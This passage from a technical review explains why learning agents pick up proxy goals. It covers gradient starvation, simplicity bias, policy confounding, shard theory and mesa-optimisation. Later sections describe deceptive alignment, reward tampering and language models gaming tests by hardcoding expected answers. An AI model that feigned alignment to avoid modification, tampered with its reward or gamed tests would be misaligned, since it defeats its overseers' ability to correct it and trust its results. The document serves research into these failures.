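The weights stop changing when $\Sigma w=q$, which happens at $w=(0,1)$. The critic then relies on the coin alone, but it takes a long time to get there. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ solve $\lambda^2-10\lambda+1.71=0$, so

$$\lambda=5\pm\sqrt{23.29}\approx 9.83\ \text{and}\ 0.17$$

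Along each eigenvector, the distance to the final weights shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, independently of the other. The fast eigenvector is about $(0.956,\,0.293)$ and the slow one about $(-0.293,\,0.956)$. The final weights $(0,1)$ have a component of 0.293 along the fast one. If the fast phase finished before the slow direction had moved at all, the weights would be

$$w\approx0.293\times(0.956,\,0.293)\approx(0.280,\,0.086)$$

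The wall's contribution is three times its weight, or about 0.84, while the coin contributes about 0.09. The rest of training has to move the value from the wall to the coin, at a rate about 56 times slower. In practice the two phases overlap a little. With a learning rate of 0.01, training goes as follows:

| Steps | Wall's contribution | Coin's contribution | Mean squared error | Value of a wall without a coin (truth: −1) |
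|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 320 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.005 | −0.69 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | below 0.001 | −0.98 |

The first 20 steps remove 84% of the error, and the next 30 remove only three percentage points more. An engineer who stops when the curve flattens gets a critic that is right in 95% of cases but gives a bare wall a high value. A held-out test set with the same mix of cases would not reveal the problem, since it also contains few exceptions.

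Longer training corrects this critic, but more slowly when the features disagree less often. If they disagree in 1% of cases instead of 5%, the slow phase is about 280 times slower than the fast one. If they never disagree, the small eigenvalue is zero and the correction never happens. Methods that search for levels where the proxy fails, such as the minimax regret training described later, in effect make that eigenvalue larger. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, can also prevent the correction. Adding half the sum of the squared weights to this loss leaves the wall with a contribution of 0.64 and the coin with 0.21, however long training lasts.

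*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses almost the same model and finds that the proxy dominates early learning when its scale times its correlation with the true cause exceeds the true cause's scale. That condition holds here, since $3\times0.9=2.7>1$. The values 2.7 and 1 are the entries of $q$, the first push that each weight receives. A proxy with three times the scale therefore leads whenever it agrees with the true cause in more than two thirds of cases. In simulations with a linear model, the learned behaviour changed where the condition predicts.

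The exponential law also holds for very wide networks. There the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another, takes the place of $\Sigma$. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this kernel to study shortcuts, features that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. They show that a shortcut can keep its influence even after training has converged. In their model, the examples form clusters, and most of the data lies in clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the size of the final weight on a cluster's direction is

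$$\frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two with 2.5% each. With a variance of 1, a large cluster's direction gets about 13 times the weight of a small one's. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are nearly equal. The coin's activation in the example above had no noise at all, which is why enough training could remove the wall's contribution completely.

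### Gradient starvation

In the first example, the coin's weight stopped growing because the wall had already removed most of the error. In the second, after an idealised fast phase, the error is about 0.08 on the cases where wall and coin agree and 1.75 on the cases where they disagree. The cases where they agree, nineteen out of twenty, then contribute almost nothing to learning about the coin. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its simple model, one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some, and learning the common feature slows learning of the rarer one.

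Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which multiplies each example's contribution to the gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the output favours the right answer. The multiplier is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at 5. The standard reward-model loss has the same form, with $m=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$. If a reward model already uses length to rank most pairs correctly with a margin of 5, those pairs have almost no further effect on what it learns about correctness.

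Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect with two interlocking crescents of points on a plane, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now learned an almost straight boundary that used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, even though this boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curve.

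Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if strengthening $i$ lowers the trained network's response to $j$. For example, in the squared-error case, the coin's contribution $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$ falls from 50% to 10% as $a$ rises from 1 to 3. They prove a corresponding result for cross-entropy, but only for two weakly coupled features and a network wide enough for its kernel to stay fixed.

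Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs. This keeps the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone, so it can still reduce its error by learning the others. On the shifted crescents, spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary. But Lim and colleagues prove that in linear networks, a very strong penalty only brings the features' relative weights to those found by squared-error training, which can still let the shortcut dominate. Large margins are therefore not the only cause of shortcut learning, and critics trained on squared error can learn shortcuts too.

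More recent measurements in *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) agree with the basic mechanism. The paper tracked the size of the gradients reaching each input type in networks that combine several kinds of data. With a shared loss, the dominant type quickly reduced the joint error, and the gradient for images, the weaker type, faded early. A separate auxiliary loss sustained the image gradient. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term "gradient starvation" for an unrelated problem, in which all the answers in a group pass or all fail, so every answer has zero advantage.

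### Simplicity bias

The scale of an activation is one reason why a network may learn one feature before another. Another is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones. For their experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature whose positive values mean one class and whose negative values mean the other needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, needs four.

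In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 50 features, one simple and 49 complex (5-slab), each of which predicted the class perfectly. To find out which features the networks used, they randomised some of them so that they carried no information about the class. Randomising all 49 complex features had no effect on how well the networks ranked examples, while randomising the simple feature reduced their ranking to chance. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

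A test with images gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs.

The networks used the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, that feature supported only 95% accuracy, while each of the 7-slab features supported 100%, and the networks scored about 95% on test data. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. These datasets are artificial, and the researchers present their explanation of failures on natural data as a conjecture.

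Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) objected in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such experiments lacked a general definition of a feature, and supplied one for networks with a single hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies non-linear networks that see fresh data at every step. The true signal is an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether two inputs match, like the key and door colours in the earlier example, and the proxy is a linear feature. When the proxy is present, an amount of data that earlier theory found sufficient for learning XOR is no longer enough.

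*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the bias as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to describe the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a coin rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a wall rule and is always right, while the wall rule is right 95% of the time. Correcting the wall rule takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the coin rule needs fewer bits in total after about 3,500 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved between features in the same order as an ideal compressor. More data can also do harm, because a complicated but unreliable feature of the training environment can then save more bits than it takes to describe. The next section's arguments from compactness apply related ideas to more capable agents.

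Simplicity bias is often useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that much research credits it with part of neural networks' ability to generalise, and that its role differs between image tasks. It causes trouble when the proxy is simpler than the intended feature, and nothing in the training procedure indicates which of the two the designers intended.

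### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for a way to predict which feature a network would use. They made images of shapes with different colours and textures, passed them through untrained networks, and trained probes on the activations. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. The networks mainly encoded colour when the features were colour and shape, and shape when they were shape and texture.

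They also tested whether a network would rely on an easier feature over a more reliable one. The input was 32 binary digits. Half carried a linear feature, which is easier to learn, and the other half carried an XOR feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network relied mostly on the linear feature once that feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, even though the XOR feature was still more reliable.

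In the network trained on images where colour and shape coincided, the unused feature, shape, was harder to read off than before training. The XOR feature was readable only when the network relied on it. This limits how well the repair described earlier, refitting only the last layer, can work. If training on the wall has weakened the encoding of the coin, the last layer may receive little information about the coin.

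In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or salience, which is how readily a given network learns to use it, apart from its predictivity. They raised availability by increasing a feature's scale, and measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut feature than the statistically best classifier did. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. A large enough difference in scale could outweigh a difference in predictivity, and deeper networks were more biased toward the available feature.

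Linear models showed little of this bias, which is consistent with the 90:10 split derived above. That split arises when the features never disagree or when training stops early. The features in Hermann and colleagues' data did disagree, and in that case a linear model trained to the end reaches the same solution whatever the scales, as in the second example. This doesn't explain the bias in their networks with non-linear units. An approximate analysis of such networks predicts that they always favour the more available of two equally predictive features.

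The size of an object in an image also affects how much a network relies on it. In pictures with a coloured circle and a coloured square, Hermann and colleagues found that a standard image network relied on the larger shape, even when its colour was a less reliable guide to the label. In photographs of birds against land or water, making the background smaller or removing its colour increased the network's accuracy on birds in an unusual setting. In a platform game, an end wall takes up much more of the screen than a coin, so these results suggest that training favours the wall. Images of single objects differ greatly from a game with moving scenery, however, and only experiments on game-playing agents can settle whether it does.

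### Where the linear analysis stops

The two-feature calculation treats the representation as fixed, but a deep network changes its representation during training, so the scales change too. A small extension shows how much this can matter. Go back to two features that always occur together, and give each of them two weights in series, so that

$$V=u_1w_1\,ax+u_2w_2\,bx$$

If $u_i=w_i$ at the start, the product $m_i=u_iw_i$ grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

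$$\frac{dm_1}{dt}=2a\,e\,m_1,\qquad\frac{dm_2}{dt}=2b\,e\,m_2$$

An early lead therefore compounds. With $a=3$, $b=1$ and both products starting at 0.001, the wall ends up with 99.3% of the value and the coin with 0.7%. The coin gets 10% in the single-layer model. Smaller initial weights increase the imbalance. These results fit the finding that depth increases the bias, although real networks also have non-linear units and weights that serve several features at once.

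A large network can also memorise exceptions, which the two-feature model cannot do. The linear critic could fit the 5% of unusual cases only by learning about the coin. In the experiment with the unreliable simple feature, the networks of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues reached 98% to nearly 100% accuracy on the training data but about 95% on new data. Since they had not learned the complex features, they had presumably memorised the exceptions. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, they no longer produce the error that could lead longer training to replace the proxy.

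The optimiser also affects how quickly each feature is learned. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, an optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix about equally large in every direction. The task was to classify handwritten digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned both features at the same time while SGD favoured the pixel. Learning features at similar speeds is therefore an advantage only if the dominant feature is the wrong one.

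*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) identifies no existing generic solution to simplicity bias and proposes one, which removes from each update the directions that dominate the network's weights. The method recovered complex features in one difficult test, but whether it works in larger networks is unknown.

Lim and colleagues found some support for the linear theory in a pretrained image network. On two datasets of natural photographs, labels that followed the shortcut matched the leading directions of the network's kernel more closely than the true labels did, as the theory predicts. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to which feature a network will learn first, but a poor guide to how much the network will finally rely on each feature or whether more training will correct that balance.

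### What reinforcement learning adds

All of these results concern supervised learning, where the examples and their labels are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the critic helps produce its own targets, and the agent's behaviour determines which examples the critic is trained on.

Bootstrapping passes value back from a reward to whatever features precede it, and it can slow the critic's learning about cases where those features appear without the reward. Suppose a critic predicts high value near the end wall, and the agent approaches an end wall that has no coin. The true return from each of the last ten states is zero, so a critic trained on full returns gets an error at all ten. With one-step bootstrapping, the target for each of the first nine is the critic's high estimate for the next state, so only the last transition produces a large error. The other nine estimates begin to change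 only after the estimate at the wall has fallen. PPO usually blends the two kinds of target, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Credit assignment is also noisy, because the policy gradient is an average over sampled runs, and their returns vary for many reasons, such as a fall into a pit. Situations that distinguish the coin from the wall are rare as well. If they make up one in twenty, about a fifth of random batches of 32 contain none.

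The agent can also create the correlation itself. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one of their gridworlds, the Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of -1. The agent sees the signal only once but can remember it. After some training, it always takes one path after a green signal and the other after a purple one. Its location then shows which signal it received, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

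Formally, a policy $\pi$ confounds a representation $\Phi$ if for some state and action

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the transition probabilities. The left side is the reward given that the agent has reached a situation with this representation by following $\pi$. The right side is the reward if someone places the agent in such a situation, whatever its history. An agent that has walked to the green goal under its usual policy always earns 1. An agent placed there may earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal. A representation that drops the signal loses nothing on the states that the policy visits, but it does lose information about the rest of the maze.

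To test this, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO then often chose the wrong goal. Their performance on the icy maze first improved during training, then fell as they settled on fixed paths. More training therefore made the agents worse at handling exceptions, the opposite of the result in the table above. The table's calculation keeps the share of exceptions at 5%, whereas an agent that settles on one route stops producing them.

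DQN agents performed well on the icy maze when they learned from their last 100,000 experiences, which included many from earlier, more varied behaviour. With only the last 10,000, their performance declined. Halvagal and colleagues had attributed differences between DQN and PPO representations mainly to the learning objective. Here the objective stayed the same and only the range of stored experience changed, so the data matter too. Making DQN agents take a random action 10% of the time helped even with the smaller store, and replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also helped in this maze. Random actions were not always enough in another gridworld, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

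*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses the key-and-door task to show how quickly an agent stops reaching the door without the key as its policy improves. Under a completely random policy, an agent in the last cell before the door has the key 83% of the time. If it takes the best action 80% of the time, it has the key there 99.7% of the time. An agent that ignores the key and looks only at its location then almost never makes a mistake.

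The choice of training signal can partly compensate. If the critic receives only the agent's location, moving right from that cell under the random policy has an advantage of about 0.31 with the key and −0.70 without it, while the $Q$-values are 1 and 0. Training on $Q$-values reinforces the move when the agent has the key but does not directly discourage it when the key is missing. Training on advantages gives the rare failure more weight than the common success. The two methods would be equivalent with exact gradients, so the difference comes from learning on finite samples.

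In three gridworlds, PPO agents coped with unfamiliar routes when trained on advantages but not when trained on $Q$-values. Many implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. This rescaling removed the benefit, which may explain why PPO failed in the earlier study. Larger batches helped the $Q$-value agents in two of the gridworlds but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments, since all three gridworlds were designed to expose policy confounding. However, Suau and colleagues cite some evidence from richer settings, where earlier studies found that agents relied on on-screen timers, their own posture or their previous actions. These cues indicate progress only as long as the agent keeps to its usual behaviour.

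## Arguments about what more capable agents will come to value

The experiments described so far used small networks and narrow tasks. Predictions about agents that train on many tasks and can plan rest more on argument than on evidence. Researchers have defended three main predictions: such agents acquire many values, each tied to particular contexts; they acquire a few values that are easy to represent; or they come to value reward itself.

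### Values built up from reinforced behaviour

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values that might also apply to artificial agents. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. A shard is an influence on decisions that forms in this way and is active only in certain contexts.

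The theory's first premise is that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever circuits were just active, including one that reaches for bright red discs. The second premise is that a circuit can respond only to what the network already detects. The baby has no concept of a lollipop yet, so it first comes to value red discs. The limit derived earlier for value functions applies here to a whole agent.

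The third premise is that early values shape later ones, because an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences next. If crying brings a red disc within reach, the brain reinforces crying too, and the two circuits join into a larger one. A more capable agent can also foresee how an experience would change it. Udell describes a student who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical. He gives the same explanation for why many people avoid heroin despite knowing how strongly it activates their reward circuitry.

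Turner has had to correct the first premise. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) originally claimed that policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that preceded a reward. A few months later he wrote that this is not true in general, and that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The difference shows up in a policy whose last layer computes a score for each action from activations $h_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities. After the agent takes action $a$ with advantage $A$, the weight from unit $i$ to that action changes by an amount proportional to

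$$A\,\big(1-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,h_i$$

If a wall detector was active when the agent made a good jump, its weight increases, even if that weight was zero and so the detector had no effect on the decision. Training can therefore attach behaviour to anything the network represented at the time, not only to the "thoughts" that led to the action.

Udell also expects every proxy the agent can represent to gain some influence if it brings in additional reward. The gradient starvation described earlier suggests that fewer proxies will, because once one proxy predicts the reward, little gradient is left to strengthen the others.

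Much of the case for shard theory rests on evidence from humans, which is mixed. *Shard theory*, a later forum post that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, someone persuaded by an argument about farming may lose the desire for meat in many contexts at once. Other critics point out that political attitudes are partly heritable, which is a difficulty for a theory in which people learn most of their values. Defenders reply that genes can affect values indirectly, through the settings of the learning process. Udell adds that people get better with age at recognising their past mistakes, although the reward circuitry has no access to their improved understanding. He thinks such problems might falsify the theory.

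In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Pope said that human values lie both in the plans that occur to a person and in how the person ranks them. When asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Proposing plans and ranking them correspond loosely to an actor and a critic, so a test in which an agent only ranks given outcomes could miss values that affect which plans it considers.

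Shard theory would lose support if agents with several well-represented proxies regularly came to rely on a single one in every context, or if agents trained on the same levels in different orders always ended up with the same values. Udell's standard is stricter, since he wants the theory to predict specific values in advance from a schedule of rewards.

### The argument from compactness

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) considers trained networks that search for actions scoring well on an internal objective. It calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Training scores the network on its behaviour, so the mesa-objective can differ from the reward.

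Hubinger and colleagues first explain why training might produce search at all. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself uses up $f(x)$ of them, and training spreads the rest over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

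This is largest where $f'(x)=N$. For instance, if $f(x)=x^2$ and $P$ is large enough, the best amount of search is $N/2$, so it grows in proportion to the number of situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

A second reason is compactness. A general procedure for solving mazes takes fewer bits to describe than a list of every turn through a long maze. A training process that favours short descriptions might therefore find the general procedure even if it uses only one maze.

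The same preference applies to the objective. Many objectives fit the training data, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several of the wrong ones are simpler than the intended one. Suppose the intended objective takes 20 bits to write down. There are about a million shorter bit strings. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of describing an objective that fits the training data, about ten simpler objectives will fit. If more varied training lowers that chance to one in a billion, there will probably be none. Their conclusion depends on how well the training environments distinguish between objectives, and the number of simpler alternatives to rule out grows exponentially with the length of the intended objective.

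How complex an objective is to describe depends on what the agent's inputs and concepts already supply. Early humans could sense food and pain directly, but they had no sensory information about DNA. To make them care about spreading their genes, evolution would have had to build in a model of DNA from scratch.

Proxies also save computation when the agent acts. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning. Training can in effect do the reasoning in advance and make the agent value useful means as ends. Marklund and colleagues study this confusion of means with ends in reward functions. According to Hubinger and colleagues, penalising slow computation therefore makes search less likely, but makes proxies more likely in any agent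 that does search.

Turner questioned this view in a forum discussion in August 2022. He asked what an agent would learn if its trainer pressed a reward button whenever it made her smile, and predicted a range of context-dependent tendencies, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. A defender of compactness replied that these tendencies need more parameters than a planner with a few simple objectives. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more of the possible networks implement it and training is more likely to find it.

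The main objection was that neural networks do not favour short programs. A single pass through a network of fixed depth can't loop, so a search that takes a few lines of code has to be laid out step by step across the layers. Searching afresh in every situation is also slower than using stored habits. Besides, a network could compactly store a rule that produces different objectives in different situations, so its values could depend on context without being a long list.

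The defender conceded part of this and proposed a general problem-solving routine that accepts many goals and stores shortcuts for common subproblems. Turner thought this was close to what he had in mind. They still disagreed about how many goals the routine would serve and whether those goals would change with the context.

The experiments on simplicity bias support the idea that networks prefer simple features, but most of them measured simplicity by something other than compactness. To test the compactness argument, researchers would have to estimate in advance how compactly a given agent's representation can express each proxy. Otherwise, they could call any proxy "simple" after an agent had learned it. The argument would be wrong if agents regularly learned the less compact of two equally reliable proxies.

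### How a wrong objective can do well in training

Hubinger and colleagues classify the ways in which a mesa-optimiser can perform well in training while pursuing something other than the reward, which they call pseudo-alignment. Their examples are mostly cleaning robots:

| Type | Why the robot does well in training | Example | How it fails later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect alignment | Pursuing its objective causes the intended result | It wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible | It scatters the dust so that it can sweep again |
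| Instrumental alignment | The intended result is a means to its objective | It wants dust in its vacuum cleaner | It vacuums the soil out of a potted plant |
| Approximate alignment | Its objective is an imperfect copy of the intended one | Its network cannot represent the intended objective exactly | It errs where the copy and the original differ |
| Suboptimality alignment | A mistake makes its objective look like the intended one | It wants less matter to exist and believes that cleaning destroys dirt | It learns that the dirt still exists and stops cleaning |

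Side-effect and instrumental alignment are both forms of proxy alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues define with a causal graph in which some variable $X$ increases both the agent's objective and the intended one. If $X$ is the agent's own objective, the intended result is a side effect, as when an agent trained to collect coins has the objective of reaching the wall and picks up the coin on the way. If $X$ is the intended objective, the agent achieves it as a means to its own, as when it collects coins to hear the jingle that follows each one. The first agent can fail if the coin is moved, and the second can fail if the jingle has another source.

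Approximate alignment corresponds to the problem of missing features discussed earlier. More capacity can fix it, but by Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning, more capacity also makes mesa-optimisers more likely.

An environment can contain enough information to identify the goal and still fail to select for agents that pursue it. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that wants to press buttons and one that wants light behave identically, so training based on behaviour cannot distinguish them.

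Deceptive alignment is a special case of instrumental alignment in which an agent understands what its training rewards and complies so that training will not change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions: the agent's objective extends beyond the next update, it has some model of what the training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. The agent's objective then hardly affects its behaviour in training, so further reward does little to correct that objective.

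The classification applies only to networks that pursue an objective by search. An agent that runs to the right out of habit can fail in the same levels without fitting any of the rows.

### Whether capable agents will want reward

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Many researchers inferred that a sufficiently capable agent would want the signal itself and try to control its source. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the coin game, such an agent would rather overwrite the score counter than touch the coin.

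One argument that more capable agents will become reward optimisers relies on proofs that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return. These proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly, and Turner objects that an agent in the real world could not do so safely. For instance, it would have to take drugs to find out how rewarding they are.

A second argument is that training selects for reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red objects and obtaining reward. An agent that learns to put away rubbish in a blue room could learn to do so for the sake of the blue walls, but nobody expects that. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet few aim for it. He adds that an agent that already cares about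 tidying would avoid pressing its own reward button, because pressing it would train the agent to care about something else.

These replies show that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but not that it is unlikely, since reward is one of the features that fit the training data perfectly. As with the coin and the wall, whether an agent learns to pursue reward depends on whether it represents reward and how easily training ties its behaviour to that representation.

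Turner added in 2023 that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms, and the disagreement prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A model-based agent, which predicts the reward of possible plans and picks the best, is built to maximise predicted reward. But Hubinger and colleagues note that training data do not determine what such a predictor outputs in unfamiliar situations. If the predictor learned to respond to the wall, the agent still runs to the wall.

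Another reply to Turner is that researchers trying to make AI systems more capable keep the algorithms that earn high rewards, so newer algorithms may produce policies that come closer to maximising reward. Turner doubts that this selection is strong enough to make policies care about reward. The researchers' aims are also compatible with a policy that has different aims. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the target states an agent acts to reach and the success metrics by which it learns. For an agent whose training has ended, reward can have been the metric without ever being a target. An agent that keeps learning after deployment is harder to classify because it acts towards targets and learns from the metric at the same time.

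Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments because language models weakened it. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to form early in training, before an agent has learned anything about reward. But a language model learns about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so it already has a concept that training can reinforce. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce them spontaneously.

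*Fitness-Seekers* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, January 2026) gives a compactness argument for taking reward-seeking seriously. Wanting reward is a single goal that applies in every task, so training may reinforce it more often than goals that apply only in some tasks. It also takes less reasoning than deceptive alignment, in which the agent seeks reward only for the sake of a further goal. Mallen points out that the same reasoning supports similar goals. An agent might want high return for its current action alone, or whatever gives it influence after deployment, even if that means getting less reward. He also thinks training could produce a patchwork of narrower motivations, so his argument makes reward-seeking a plausible outcome but not the expected one.

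Recent behaviour does not settle the matter. Language models often find unintended ways to pass, for example by writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the code. Turner classes this as specification gaming, because the model manipulates the task rather than the reward signal. He also cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic led a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong urge to tamper, but a model can choose ordinary actions for the sake of reward without tampering. His critics reply that some models seem to want to "solve the task" as a grader would judge it, and that this may be nearly as dangerous as wanting reward. A model's written reasoning is ambiguous too. Turner notes that when a model writes about getting "higher reward", it may only mean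 doing well, or may be repeating a pattern from its pretraining text.

Turner would consider his prediction refuted if an agent met two conditions after standard training, with no instruction to maximise reward. When it could either get more reward or complete the task, but not both, it would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. If models that believed the offer regularly declined it, that would be evidence against reward-seeking. A refusal from a model that distrusts its developers would be much weaker evidence, and training on the results could teach models to distrust the offer.

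### Values defined on someone else's concepts

All three predictions concern features that the agent represents. The pointers problem arises because what people value is usually part of their own model of the world. A trainer who rewards an agent for making her friend happy cares about the friend's state of mind, but she gives the reward when she sees a smile. The agent may have a concept of smiles but none that matches what she means by happiness. Even if it has one, training has to tie its behaviour to that concept rather than to smiles.

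Shard theorists argue that evolution faced the same difficulty. The genome cannot specify where in a brain the concept of death will form, so it cannot directly connect fear to that concept. Udell says the inborn reward circuits rely on simple sensory cues, yet people learn from these cues to care about much more. Pope takes this as a reason to imitate the process that produces human values. He told Filan that a painter who copies a picture may reproduce its brushwork or even its smell, while a photograph reproduces only what someone thought to measure. Filan answered that engineers have much finer control over a camera. The comparison also assumes that the copied process starts from similar concepts and receives similar experience, which is uncertain for an artificial agent.

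The pointers problem would be less serious if separately trained networks reliably formed the concepts people use. To show this for happiness, a probe would have to match people's judgements both in ordinary cases and in cases where happiness occurs without its usual signs or the signs occur without happiness.

Even a value attached to the right concept can lose its meaning if the agent later replaces that concept. Peter de Blanc named this an ontological crisis in 2011. An agent that values certain states of its world model may adopt a better model that does not contain those states. De Blanc looked for ways to translate between the two models so that they behave as similarly as possible. If $P(s\mid s')$ says how far a new state $s'$ corresponds to each old state $s$, the translated value is

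$$U_{\text{new}}(s')=\sum_s P(s\mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

Suppose the old model contains only "coin", worth 10, and "no coin", worth 0, and the new one also distinguishes a real coin from a painted one. The painted coin looks like the old "coin" but acts like "no coin" when the agent touches it. A translation based on appearance values it at 10, one based on touch values it at 0, and one that weighs both equally values it at 5. The old values don't determine which translation to use, because the old model didn't distinguish real coins from painted ones.

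Something similar can happen inside a neural network. If further training changes the representation $\phi$ but leaves the value weights $w$ alone, the same weights multiply features that now represent something else. Further reward training can correct the weights, but that correction is missing if an agent keeps improving its world model after reward training ends. Researchers could test whether this matters in practice by continuing to train an agent's representation on prediction alone, with its value weights fixed, and repeating the tests of which features its value function tracks. If the results stayed the same through large changes in the representation, ontological crises would be a smaller risk for agents of that kind.

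## Experiments that train agents where goal and proxy coincide

Testing the predictions about capable agents directly would require training a large model many times and comparing the values it acquired, which is too expensive. Researchers instead use small game-playing agents, which are cheap enough to train repeatedly. They train these agents in levels where a goal and a proxy coincide, then separate the two and record which one each agent pursues.

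### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues published the first such experiments in deep reinforcement learning. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels, and trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels of each. In their version of CoinRun, the coin was at the right end of every training level. When they placed it randomly in new levels, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin.

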